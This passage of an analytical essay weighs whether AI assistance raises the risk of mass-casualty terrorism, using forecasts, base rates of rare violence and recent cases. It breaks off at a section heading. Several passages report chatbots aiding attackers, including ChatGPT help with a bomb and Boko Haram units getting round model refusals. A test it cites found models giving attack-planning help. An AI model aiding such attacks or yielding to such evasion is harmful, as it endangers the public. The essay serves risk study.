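Righetti's evidence includes a survey that asked biosecurity experts and highly rated forecasters what share of lone actors would spend at least a given time developing a biological weapon. It also includes researcher Rose Hadshar's estimates, based on public reports, of how long real plots lasted. To check whether these figures were sensible, Righetti looked at how long ordinary people stick to a diet.

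| Evidence | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Biosecurity experts (median) | 50% | 20% | 8% | – |
| Forecasters (median) | 50% | 25% | 8% | – |
| 13 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots since 1945 | over 46% | over 38% | over 23% | over 8% |
| 14 lone-actor plots since 9/11, mostly with explosives | over 67% | over 33% | over 7% | over 7% |
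| People in a dieting study | under 71% | under 44% | – | – |

The survey figures in the table come from Righetti's appendix. The main text gives lower medians for the same survey, about 35%, 15% and 5%, so the forecasts are less settled than they look. In both sets of figures, most people are forecast to stop before six months and very few to last a year.

The real plots lasted somewhat longer than the forecasts suggest, particularly those involving unconventional weapons. Many ended in arrest and might otherwise have continued, so their recorded lengths may be too short. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely come to anyone's attention, and leaving them out makes attackers look more patient than they are. With only 13 plots, each one accounts for almost eight percentage points. Righetti also cites research finding that more independent lone actors plan for longer and pursue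 more destructive weapons. If that holds for biological weapons, the people most likely to try them are not typical lone actors.

Righetti's estimate of success depends heavily on the few who persist. The median respondent gave someone with a first degree in science or engineering a 0.8% chance of succeeding in the laboratory after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Between three months and a year, the chance of success rises almost ninefold, while the number of people still trying falls to about a quarter. People who last at least a year therefore account for 63% of this group's expected successes, and those who last at least six months for 85%.

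The impatient majority of violent extremists adds almost nothing to the present risk, as the sceptics say. Righetti concludes that an AI system would make a large difference only if it greatly sped up novices within the three to six months that most of them would spend on an attempt.

The same figures show what would happen if an AI system managed that. On Righetti's central estimate, about 1/t of the people who put in one month are still working after t months. If AI cut a year's work to three months, the share who lasted long enough to finish would rise fourfold, from a twelfth to a third. Across Righetti's range of uncertainty about the drop-out rate, the increase would be anywhere from twofold to about ninefold.

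Righetti illustrates the effect with ten imaginary plotters. Eight give up after a month, when they have had time for one attempt with a 10% chance of success. The other two continue for three months, long enough to make three attempts, with a 50% chance of success overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI allows all ten to make three attempts in the first month, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.5 = 5, even though they are no more persistent.

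The patience objection therefore weakens as the work gets shorter. However, laboratory work has delays that advice cannot remove, and CSIS lists hands-on skill, equipment and materials among the remaining obstacles. Even without shortening the work, an AI system might keep users going by encouraging them when their motivation fades.

### Patient attackers and what they did

Some attackers have been very patient. The 9/11 hijackers trained for a long time, and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. But neither is quite the person Amodei fears. The hijackers' plot was built from familiar methods. Kaczynski made small bombs aimed mostly at individuals and killed three people in all. He had the patience and education for something much larger but does not seem to have wanted it.

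Aum Shinrikyo is closer to what Amodei fears, because it was patient and wanted to kill on a large scale. Righetti notes that its members switched to the nerve agent sarin when their biological weapons did not work. Even this group turned to an easier method after failing, but that method was still a chemical weapon. With better advice, they might not have needed to switch. Such people are rare, but the arguments about supporters, reliability and patience apply least well to them.

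### What attackers have used AI for

In an early case, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. Glazzard and colleagues recount that he had discussed with an AI chatbot his plan to assassinate the Queen. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes three cases from early 2025 that were also simple, drawn from a study by Steven Stalinsky. The New Orleans attacker used smart glasses with AI features to prepare and carry out his truck attack. On the same day, a man who had consulted ChatGPT set off a device in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel and shot himself just before it exploded. In March, a teenager in Israel consulted ChatGPT before entering a police station with a blade and trying to stab an officer.

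An attacker doesn't need a language model to attack a policeman with a blade. The Las Vegas bombing is a better example of technical help. Breaking Defense reports that police called it the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The bomber was the only person who died.

In November 2026 the Czech news site Novinky.cz reported, in *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of technology, knew of more than 30 public cases in which people had used AI to prepare or carry out violence. It linked them to more than 70 deaths, a little over two per case. One was the February school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, in which eight people died. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier but had not alerted the police. In late August, according to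 ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, Montreal police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

These totals count people who used AI, whether or not it made a difference. Some attackers would surely have killed without it. The number of cases is also likely to grow simply because more people use chatbots for all kinds of tasks.

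The November 2025 bombing near Delhi's Red Fort was more technically ambitious. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. According to the Indian investigators' charge sheet, cited by CSIS, the main suspect also used YouTube and wanted to learn how to make an explosive rocket. The AI advice went to someone trying to move up to a more difficult but still conventional weapon.

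The most detailed evidence on an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency, and published her findings in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises them. Both of the group's main factions had set up special units to question AI systems and pass the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to train selected leaders, and 30 to 50 people attended one session. The models sometimes refused to answer, but trained users told Juelich they could often get round the refusals.

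Former members said they had used AI to work on explosives, identify and repair captured weapons, plan operations and review them afterwards. One described sending 200 fighters on a mission and losing 60. He said they learned from AI that a unit of 20 was sometimes better. A former commander said AI had helped fighters learn to jump trenches on motorcycles, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

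These are former members' recollections, and Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities or claim that it had made otherwise impossible attacks possible. She does argue that analysts have underestimated how quickly terrorists adopt AI. A year earlier, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) had described adoption as relatively slow. Juelich and Wells disagree more about speed than about purpose, because Wells also found that extremists used AI mainly to improve things they already did. Glazzard and colleagues similarly found gains in efficiency but no new kinds of planning.

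None of these cases shows an attacker using AI to move from guns and bombs to a weapon meant to kill thousands. Boko Haram's explosives and tactics may have become more sophisticated, and the Delhi suspect wanted to build something more complicated, but both stayed with conventional violence. However, some of Juelich's interviewees said Boko Haram had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, which she treats as a warning. The group had not ruled out such weapons despite having territory and supporters to consider.

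The cases fit the sceptics' view that extremists prefer familiar methods, but they are not a strong test of it. Short plots come to light sooner than long ones. Someone who began a year-long project with a model released in the summer of 2026 would not appear in these records yet, unless the police had already caught them. Most of the documented cases also involve older models, which could do less for an ambitious attacker than current ones.

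Juelich's interviews also suggest that AI could weaken the preference for proven methods. One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). Byman and Subrahmanian cite losses from failed experiments as one of the main reasons terrorists are cautious about new weapons. If AI makes experiments safer and less wasteful, groups will have less reason to avoid them, although a group that depends on popular support would still have to consider whom the weapon might kill.

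## The opposing view that one willing person is enough

Most extremists prefer guns and bombs, but that doesn't protect anyone from the few who don't. People who worry about AI and terrorism mostly accept that such extremists are rare, but they argue that this is reassuring only while an attack also requires rare skills. If millions of people could attempt one, somebody eventually would, and a single success could be catastrophic.

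### People who could and people who would

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument. In *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), he wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be different, because individuals or small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

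Joy had Theodore Kaczynski in mind. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. "We’re lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote. Joy was assuming that Kaczynski would have released a disease if he had known how, which is doubtful, since he aimed most of his bombs at individuals. Joy wrote at length about what one person might become able to do, but he did not estimate how many people would try.

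*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and it treats the chance of a deadly engineered pandemic as proportional to that number. By that reasoning, the risk would rise a thousandfold if AI made a thousand times as many people capable. This assumes that the newly capable people are as likely to attack as the original 30,000.

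Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of AI companies' safety policies, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that few people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon. He calls the overlap with people who would want to "even smaller". An AI system as good as a human expert would give any determined user an expert adviser. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) restates Karnofsky's point about overlap slightly more strongly, describing two populations with "little to no overlap". Transformer, which quoted Manheim on how few people want to commit terrorism, also reports that those who do rarely have the biological expertise. So people on both sides of the debate agree that the two groups hardly overlap at present.

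When few people are willing to attack and few have the skill, it can happen by chance that nobody is both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 10 million is willing in a given year and that willingness is unrelated to skill. If 30,000 people had the skill, one of them would be willing about once every 333 years. If the number of skilled people rose to a billion, 100 of them would be willing every year.

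Karnofsky worries about AI well before it makes everyone capable of a mass-casualty attack. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and suggests drawing the line at AI systems that would give that person more than about a 10% chance of success. Righetti's central estimate is that only about one in six people who put in a month would continue for six months. Karnofsky also acknowledges that controls on materials could keep such weapons out of reach even for someone with expert advice.

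### Whether skilled people are less willing

Amodei thinks ability and motive may be negatively correlated, meaning the people most able to carry out a huge attack are less likely than others to want one. Someone who could release a plague today is probably disciplined, with a doctorate in molecular biology and a promising career, and therefore has a lot to lose. Amodei treats Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins as rare exceptions. He fears AI will break the correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the capabilities of a virologist.

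Many terrorists are well educated, which is one difficulty for this view. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst at the think tank New America, summarises the evidence in CTC Sentinel (2026). He and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. More than half had attended university, and all the masterminds had degrees. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog looked at 335 terrorists of various ideologies and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had gone to university.

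Amodei replies that we would expect this if successful attacks require ability, because those who succeed will then be able people, even if able people are generally less willing to attack. For example, suppose that 10,000 people out of a million have the skill for a certain attack. The table shows what happens if AI gives everyone else the same skill.

| Invented case | Willing per 10,000 skilled people | Willing per 10,000 unskilled people | Willing and able today | Willing and able with AI | Increase |
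|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people are less willing | 1 | 5 | 1 | 496 | 496-fold |
| No difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100-fold |
| Skilled people are more willing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 104 | 21-fold |

In all three cases, everyone who succeeds today is skilled, so we cannot infer which case is real from the education of successful attackers. The number of capable people rises 100-fold in each case, but the number of dangerous people rises 100-fold only in the middle one. If Amodei is right about the correlation, assuming that risk is proportional to the number of capable people understates the danger. His argument does not depend on the correlation, though, because the danger still grows 21-fold in this example if he is wrong about it.

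His reply is convincing for Bergen and Pandey's 79 men, who were involved in some of the most ambitious jihadist attacks, but less so for Gambetta and Hertog's broader sample if many of those people took part in simple violence. Engineers are not virologists, but their prominence among terrorists makes it hard to believe that technical education in general keeps people peaceful.

AI may also give the least skilled people little help. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an account of an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, reports that people with real skill but room to improve gain the most, and complete beginners gain less. Amodei's assessment of models is similar. In January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, though not one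 in biology, through the whole process. He also said that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If so, AI would help science graduates well before it helped disturbed loners, and by Amodei's reasoning the graduates are less likely to be willing to attack.

### School shootings and the latent pool

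In a footnote, Amodei predicts that "a substantial population" with the motive to kill but little skill would begin to attack if lack of ability no longer stopped them. He says this already happens with crimes that need little ability, such as school shootings. The people he describes would belong to the latent pool.

School shootings show that some people with no special skill want to kill many others and will act when they have the means. But these shootings are rare, even though they are easy to carry out in the United States. The number of people who would attempt a mass-casualty attack if they had the means could therefore be large compared with the handful who have attempted biological attacks, and still be a tiny share of the population.

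The comparison also assumes that someone who shoots people at a school would want to kill thousands of strangers. Many school shooters attack a place they know and resent. Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks why a disturbed person would attempt a biological attack instead of buying a rifle and shooting people at a mall. His doubt is probably justified for most such people, but some shooters wanted more deaths than they caused. At Columbine High School in 1999, the two attackers planted large bombs that failed to explode and could have killed far more people than their guns did.

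Some expressions of destructive intent take almost no effort. The forum post *The desire to end the world* describes ChaosGPT, one of the first AI agents to run in a continuous loop, which somebody created with the explicit goal of destroying the world. ChaosGPT was probably a stunt, and it is weak evidence about who would spend months on a real attack.

### The chance of at least one attempt

Amodei writes that even if the motive to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that each of N people has the same small chance p of making a serious attempt in a given year, and that they decide independently. Each person has a chance of 1 − p of not trying, so the chance that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

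1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−pN), where pN is the average size of the pool. To cover several years, N counts person-years, so 100 million people over ten years give an N of one billion. The next table uses an invented p of one in 10 billion per person-year.

| Who is capable of the attack | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 specialists | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.009% |
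| 100 million graduates | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 340 million people, roughly the US population | 3% | 29% | 64% |
| 8 billion people, roughly everyone | 55% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

A rate of willingness low enough to make an attempt very unlikely among specialists would make one almost certain within a decade if everyone were capable. This is the strongest part of the case against the sceptics because it accepts their claim that willing people are extraordinarily rare.

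The result still depends on p, the chance that one person makes an attempt in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt passes 50% when the number of person-years reaches about 0.69 divided by p. Amodei speaks of adding up the risk "across millions of people and a few years". Ten million people over five years, for example, make 50 million person-years, so an attempt is more likely than not only if p is above about one in 72 million. With the table's p of one in 10 billion, the chance would be 0.5%. Researchers' estimates of willingness differ enough to change whether an attempt is likely.

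Also, one willing person is enough only if that person is likely to succeed. In the earlier invented example, 20% of willing people persisted and 10% of those succeeded, so only one in 50 willing people carried out a successful attack. If the same shares applied to the table's last row, the chance of a successful attack within ten years would be about 15%. If AI then doubled the share who succeed, the chance would rise to 27%.

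A 15% chance could still mean more expected deaths than all current terrorism. If each success killed a million people, the expected toll in this example would be about 160,000 deaths over the decade, compared with about 56,000 from terrorism worldwide at the 2025 rate. Amodei thinks casualties could run into the millions, and that this justifies serious precautions.

### Copycats and changing fashions

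Some people are far more likely to attack than others, but this hardly affects the result as long as each person's chance is small, because the result then depends almost entirely on the average chance. The formula is inaccurate when one person's decision influences another's, or when something changes many people's willingness at once.

Suppose we expect one attempt per decade on average. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in a decade is 63%. If they come in bursts of five at the same average rate, there will be one burst every 50 years on average, and the chance of any attempt in a decade falls to 18%.

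Copycats might also add to the total if a first attack inspires people who would otherwise never have tried. The chance of a first attempt would stay at 63%, but more attempts would follow. If every two attempts inspire one more on average, the expected total doubles, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

In a footnote, Amodei gives a possible example of changing fashions in violence. He writes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied famous predecessors, and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s while serial killing declined. He thinks no technological change triggered this shift. He offers no evidence that fashion explains it, and better policing may account for some of the decline in serial killing. But if he is right, people do not simply choose the most destructive method available, and an easier method could go unused for years, which supports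 the sceptics.

If biological attacks can become fashionable, a quiet past is also less reassuring. Suppose there is an even chance that they never do and nobody tries, and an even chance that they do and we expect two attempts per decade. The average is still one per decade, but the chance of at least one attempt in a decade is 43% instead of 63%. Years without an attack before the fashion began would tell us little about what would happen afterwards, and one famous attack might start it. Governments would presumably respond by making further attacks harder, which the formula also ignores.

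Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model that has similar limits. In that model, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, and the size of one loss does not affect the size of the next. They warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

### Who the willing might be

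In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres asked, "If the means were available, who exactly would destroy the world?" and complained that researchers on existential risk had barely discussed the question. According to *Who shapes global risk*, two further papers in 2018 tried to catalogue the individuals and groups who might destroy the world on purpose or by accident. Torres argued for more concern about people with omnicidal beliefs, which favour killing everyone, as dangerous technologies become easier to obtain. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a separate category for extermination by a small group of people with AI assistance. These lists of possible attackers do not include how many such people exist.

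Some omnicidal motives would not show up in records of terrorism. A person might believe that the natural world would be better off without humans, or that extinction would prevent a great deal of suffering. They would have no reason to attempt a small attack, which would cause suffering without achieving their goal. They might also be patient and careful, since they would believe they were doing the right thing. But very few people hold such views, and most radical environmentalists would regard human extinction as a disaster. Believing that extinction would be good is also very different from being willing to kill people.

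The FBI now uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes out of "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian say that many of these people seek mass casualties and, with no supporters of their own, care little about the harm to society.

The number of cases has grown quickly. In May 2025 ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025) reported more than 250 investigations into 764, a network that preys on children. By December the FBI had more than 350 investigations into 764 and other nihilistic groups, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) from NCITE, a US research centre on terrorism. On 18 November 2026 the bureau's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told the House Homeland Security Committee that there were more than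 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism. IANS's *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026) puts the year's increase at about 85%. That implies roughly 800 cases before the rise, more than twice NCITE's figure, so the two counts probably cover different things.

Most of these cases may not involve anyone planning to kill on a large scale. Members of 764 and similar networks typically befriend children aged 10 to 17 online and then blackmail them into harmful acts. The FBI cautions that some participants want sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging and have no nihilistic motive. The bureau has also set up a dedicated unit for these investigations, which is likely to find more cases even if the number of offenders stays the same. The figures are evidence that hatred of society can spread through online groups, but they are not an estimate of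 how many people are willing to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators in September 2026 that the bureau had stopped 1,100 people from carrying out terrorist attacks in the United States in 18 months (IANS, *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers*, 2026). That is about 730 people a year, whereas ISD counted 35 disrupted plots in 2025. The two figures could agree only if the average plot had about 20 members, but the cases Patel described had far fewer, with eight suspects in one and five in another. Either the FBI has stopped many plots that ISD does not know about, or its total includes people who were not close to carrying out an attack. Officials have often made such claims without supporting them, so the figure is weak evidence of a large pool of willing attackers.

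### Groups that wanted such weapons and failed

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that wanted to kill on an enormous scale and tried to. The apocalyptic cult had tens of thousands of followers and recruited some of Japan's most talented graduates. Seiichi Endo, its leading biologist, had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce biological weapons, but the cult's biological attacks killed nobody. (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but that was Shoko Asahara.)

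*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Aum as having "limited expertise" and argues that a similar group with AI could do far more damage. The description is misleading for an organisation with hundreds of scientists, though it is fair if it means that few of them had the particular skills required. Aum may therefore have failed because its scientists lacked advice that AI might have supplied. But it had many trained people and a lot of money, so its difficulties may instead have been ones that advice does not solve.

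Other groups had little more success. Bergen recounts that Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Afghanistan before 9/11 and claimed to have material for a bomb, which was almost certainly false. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not. The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine dozens of times and later made mustard agent, but only at low concentrations. Bergen also lists three individual extremists, in Britain, Germany and India, who tried to obtain or make the poison ricin but never used it on anyone.

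Bergen concludes that terrorists could not build true weapons of mass destruction because the barriers were so high. Their failed programmes are the strongest historical evidence against the claim that scarce motive is the whole explanation. In the four-factor model, these groups were already willing and often persistent, but their chance of success was close to zero. For them, at least, ability was a limit, and AI might ease it.

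The record weakens the sceptics' case less if we consider what each group was trying to do. Only Aum clearly made repeated attempts to kill very large numbers of people with such weapons. Bin Laden publicly described his supposed weapons as a deterrent, and meeting with a scientist does not amount to an attempt. The Islamic State used its chlorine bombs against Iraqi and Kurdish forces, often as one more battlefield weapon. So there may have been one organisation that tried hard to carry out an attack meant to kill tens of thousands, and a few others that showed interest.

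Mauroni challenges his readers to "name one" existing terrorist group with such goals. He also doubts that a disturbed loner could handle the materials safely, keep the plan secret and avoid the police. He accepts that an AI model without safeguards could help with some stages of the work, but he expects other stages to remain big obstacles. Byman and Subrahmanian's point that most groups lack interest in such attacks supports his view.

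Mauroni's challenge is fair against the claim that many organisations are waiting for better technology. It is less effective against the argument that one willing person is enough, because that person need not belong to a group that anyone can name. Difficulty may also partly explain why so few groups have tried. A group that watched Aum spend a fortune on biological weapons and kill nobody with them had a good reason not to copy it. If so, the small number of attempts partly reflects a lack of ability that AI might remove, and is not a pure measure of motive.

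Even the sceptics do not dismiss the danger entirely. Byman and Subrahmanian write that small probabilities with catastrophic consequences "justify sustained vigilance". Bergen, who is scathing about the exaggerated fears before the Iraq War, thinks the present danger is more credible because the warnings come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. That is not a strong reason by itself, since companies can benefit from making their products sound powerful. He also cites better evidence from Tech Against Terrorism, which tested 27 AI models. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack meant to kill many people. But the test did not measure how many people would use this help.

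Mauroni would rather gather intelligence on the sources of the threat than regulate AI data centres. That approach is suited to detecting an organisation like Aum, whose tens of thousands of followers gave the police plenty of chances to notice something. It is much less suited to detecting a lone actor with an uncensored local model, unless the person talks about the plan, as Mauroni expects most would.

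## Estimates of how many people would try

If one willing person is enough, the danger depends on p, each person's yearly chance of making a serious attempt. The most detailed estimate of p is Righetti's radicalization rate, which counts only people who spend at least a month trying to start an epidemic with a virus. It leaves out people who only tell a pollster that a pandemic would do the planet good, and people who would use a weapon only if someone else had built it.

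The table lists Righetti's reference classes, with his counts and the rates that follow from them.

| Reference class | Cases | Person-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots who attempted murder-suicide, 1970–2024 | 6 | 18 million | 1 in 3 million |
| US serial killers (two or more separate murders), 1980s | 768 | 2.5 billion | 1 in 3 million |
| US serial killers, early 2010s | 117 | 2.5 billion | 1 in 21 million |
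| US mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 845 | 10.5 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| US mass shootings in public places, 1976–2018 | 158 | 10.5 billion | 1 in 66 million |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 32 | 13.8 billion | 1 in 430 million |
| Science graduates who sought biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | about 6.5 | 630 million | 1 in 97 million |
| Cases since 1970 that might have turned to epidemics | about 2.5 | 1.1 billion | 1 in 450 million |

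Several of these calculations use a recent population figure for the whole period. There were fewer American adults and far fewer airline pilots in the 1970s, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

### People who already have the means

Airline pilots are the most useful comparison because they can already kill a planeload of strangers without any new skill, money or accomplice. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Righetti counts six such attempts since 1970, with others suspected, among roughly 333,000 commercial pilots.

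One case per 3 million pilot-years is a low rate for people who could kill a hundred or more on any working day. The sceptics are right that ability alone rarely produces an attack. But the same rate would be alarming in a larger population. If the roughly 20 million science graduates worldwide who could afford a laboratory were equally willing and had equally easy means, we would expect about seven attempts a year.

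People able to start an epidemic would probably be less willing to do so than pilots are to crash an aircraft, though. Someone in a brief crisis can crash an aircraft in minutes, and many of the pilots who did so presumably mainly wanted to die and accepted the passengers' deaths without seeking them. Starting an epidemic would take months of work and a wish to kill thousands. On the other hand, airlines screen their pilots' health, and a colleague in the cockpit can sometimes intervene, so the pilot rate may understate how often unscreened people would do the same. Righetti judges that attempts to start an epidemic are more than ten times rarer than pilot murder-suicides, which would put the rate below 1 in 30 million.

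Sceptics usually cite biology PhDs as an example of capable people who do not attack. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for an attempt. If there had been that many throughout the past 25 years, the total would be 3.75 million person-years, and as far as public records show, none of them tried to start an epidemic.

That record rules out a high rate of willingness but not a moderate one. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, we would expect about 38 attempts over those 25 years, and it is hard to believe all of them stayed secret. At 1 in 3.3 million, the rate Righetti uses for this group, we would expect about one, with a one in three chance of none. Counting Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, would give one case in about 4 million person-years, close to the pilots' rate. But unlike influenza, anthrax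 doesn't spread from person to person, and Ivins may have wanted to win support for his vaccine research.

It's also unclear how many biologists have the means. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports an estimate by Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network, who started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and PhDs in industry. He assumed that only a tenth have a crucial piece of expertise, that a tenth of laboratories have the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough. That leaves 40 to 70 people. Other experts disagreed about how hard the science is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. Righetti puts the number of PhDs who could do it at about 20,000.

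If Montague is right, the biologists' restraint is almost no evidence about motive. Seventy people over 25 years make only 1,750 person-years. Even if one in 10,000 of them were willing each year, an extraordinarily high rate, there would be an 84% chance that nobody had tried. Pilots don't raise this problem, because every one of them can crash an aircraft.

### Shooters, serial killers and assassins

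Like the people Amodei fears, many mass shooters have no special skill and want to kill several people. But most of the 845 shootings in the table happened outside public places, and many of those were presumably killings within families or during other crimes. The 158 public shootings are closer to indiscriminate killing, but they usually kill far fewer people than an epidemic would, and an attacker can prepare for a shooting in much less than a month. Righetti again thinks attempts to start an epidemic are at least ten times rarer.

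Serial killers are better evidence of patience, since they keep killing over months or years. But they choose individual victims, and nothing about murdering people one at a time implies a wish to kill thousands. The database Righetti uses also puts their average IQ at 94.5, slightly below the American average, so few of them would have been likely to manage advanced laboratory work. (His rates come out right only if the 768 and 117 are totals for a whole decade. If they were yearly counts, serial killers would be ten times more common than he calculates.)

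A plot to kill a president may be the closest match in effort to an attempt to start an epidemic. It usually takes planning, and the plotter must accept a high chance of failure and of prison or death. But the plotter wants to kill one particular person, often for political reasons or for fame, and may have no wish to hurt anyone else. Righetti supposes that attempts to start an epidemic are rarer, but isn't sure they are ten times rarer, because killing a president is such a specific ambition. He treats the rate of these plots as reasonably close to a best guess for the rate of attempts to start an epidemic.

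### People who have sought biological weapons

Past attempts at biological weapons most closely resemble the act itself, but there are very few of them. The database Righetti consulted lists 48 cases between 1993 and 2024, 13 of which involved something other than a toxin. At least half of the people whose education was known had been to university. Righetti therefore counts 6.5 cases among 21 million science graduates, which gives 1 in 97 million. But many of these people may have had no interest in killing 10,000 others.

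Rose Hadshar tried to allow for this by reviewing groups that had sought unconventional weapons and asking whether each would have pursued an epidemic if biology had made it feasible. She classed Aum Shinrikyo as a strong case and six others as possible cases, including the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and some unnamed Christian millenarians. From these she estimated about 2.5 relevant cases since 1970.

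A rate per person is hard to estimate from a count of groups. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of scientists but counts as a single case. Another of the six, the World Islamic Front, was an alliance that Osama bin Laden announced in 1998, so it probably overlaps with al-Qaeda. With so few cases, removing one or counting a group's members separately would change the rate substantially.

Righetti also reviewed 15 people who, according to Émile Torres, had wanted to destroy humanity or large parts of it. He considered only about three of them close matches: Theodore Kaczynski, Aum's biologist Seiichi Endo and Eric Harris, one of the Columbine attackers. He then added Ivins. From this he guessed that between 0.5 and 3 science graduates per generation would try to cause an epidemic, or between 1 in 840 million and 1 in 140 million a year. Harris was still at school and Kaczynski mostly bombed individuals,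 so the guess relies partly on speculation about what these men would have done with other means.

### From beliefs to attempts

Righetti's other approach starts with people's beliefs. He estimates how many Americans hold views that could justify causing an epidemic, how many of them support violence, and how many of those who support violence act on it. He credits most of the framework to the researcher Damon Binder.

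| Step | Range assumed | Middle result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 15 to 64 | – | 210 million |
| Hold a belief that could justify an epidemic | 0.05% to 0.5% | 330,000 |
| Support a violent version of it | 2% to 8%, multiplied by up to 4 | 27,000 |
| Act violently on it in a given year | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 6,000 | about 0.45 |
| Choose an epidemic as the method | 10% to 50% | 0.1 |

The beliefs are misanthropy, radical environmentalism and the conviction that the world must end before it can be saved. Pollsters rarely ask about these, so Righetti compared the sizes of online communities. Reddit's environmental forum, for example, had about 1.6 million members, and its misanthropic and anti-natalist forums had 90,000 to 200,000. Scaling the number of American environmentalists found in polls by that ratio suggests 1 to 4 million misanthropes. He settled on a lower figure of about 450,000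 for all three beliefs together, apparently because many people in such forums are joking, though nobody knows how many.

Estimates of the share who act come from movements with better records, where very few people who endorse violence in a survey commit it. About 8% of American Muslims told pollsters that suicide bombing in defence of Islam could be justified, which is roughly 185,000 people. About 29 Americans a year joined jihadist groups, or one for every 6,300 of those supporters. There were 1.6 jihadist attacks a year in the United States, or one for every 115,500 supporters. The same method gives one far-right killing a year for every 650,000 people who thought political murder was justified.

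In the last step, Righetti assumes that between a tenth and a half of violent misanthropes and similar people would choose to cause an epidemic. He has no data for this share and calls it highly uncertain. His central estimate is one attempt every ten years in the United States, or one a year for every 2.1 billion people, with a 90% range from one per 120 million to one per 38 billion.

The funnel looks far more reassuring than the reference classes partly because that figure is a median. The average in Righetti's simulations is higher, at 0.46 attempts a year, because a few combinations of assumptions produce many attempts. The average is the better guide to how many attempts to expect, and it works out at 1 in 460 million, almost the same as for the presidential plots and Hadshar's cases. Righetti still considers the funnel an underestimate because it covers only three ideologies. It also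 leaves out people with no ideology, such as Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024 without any clear political motive.

### What experts and forecasters expected

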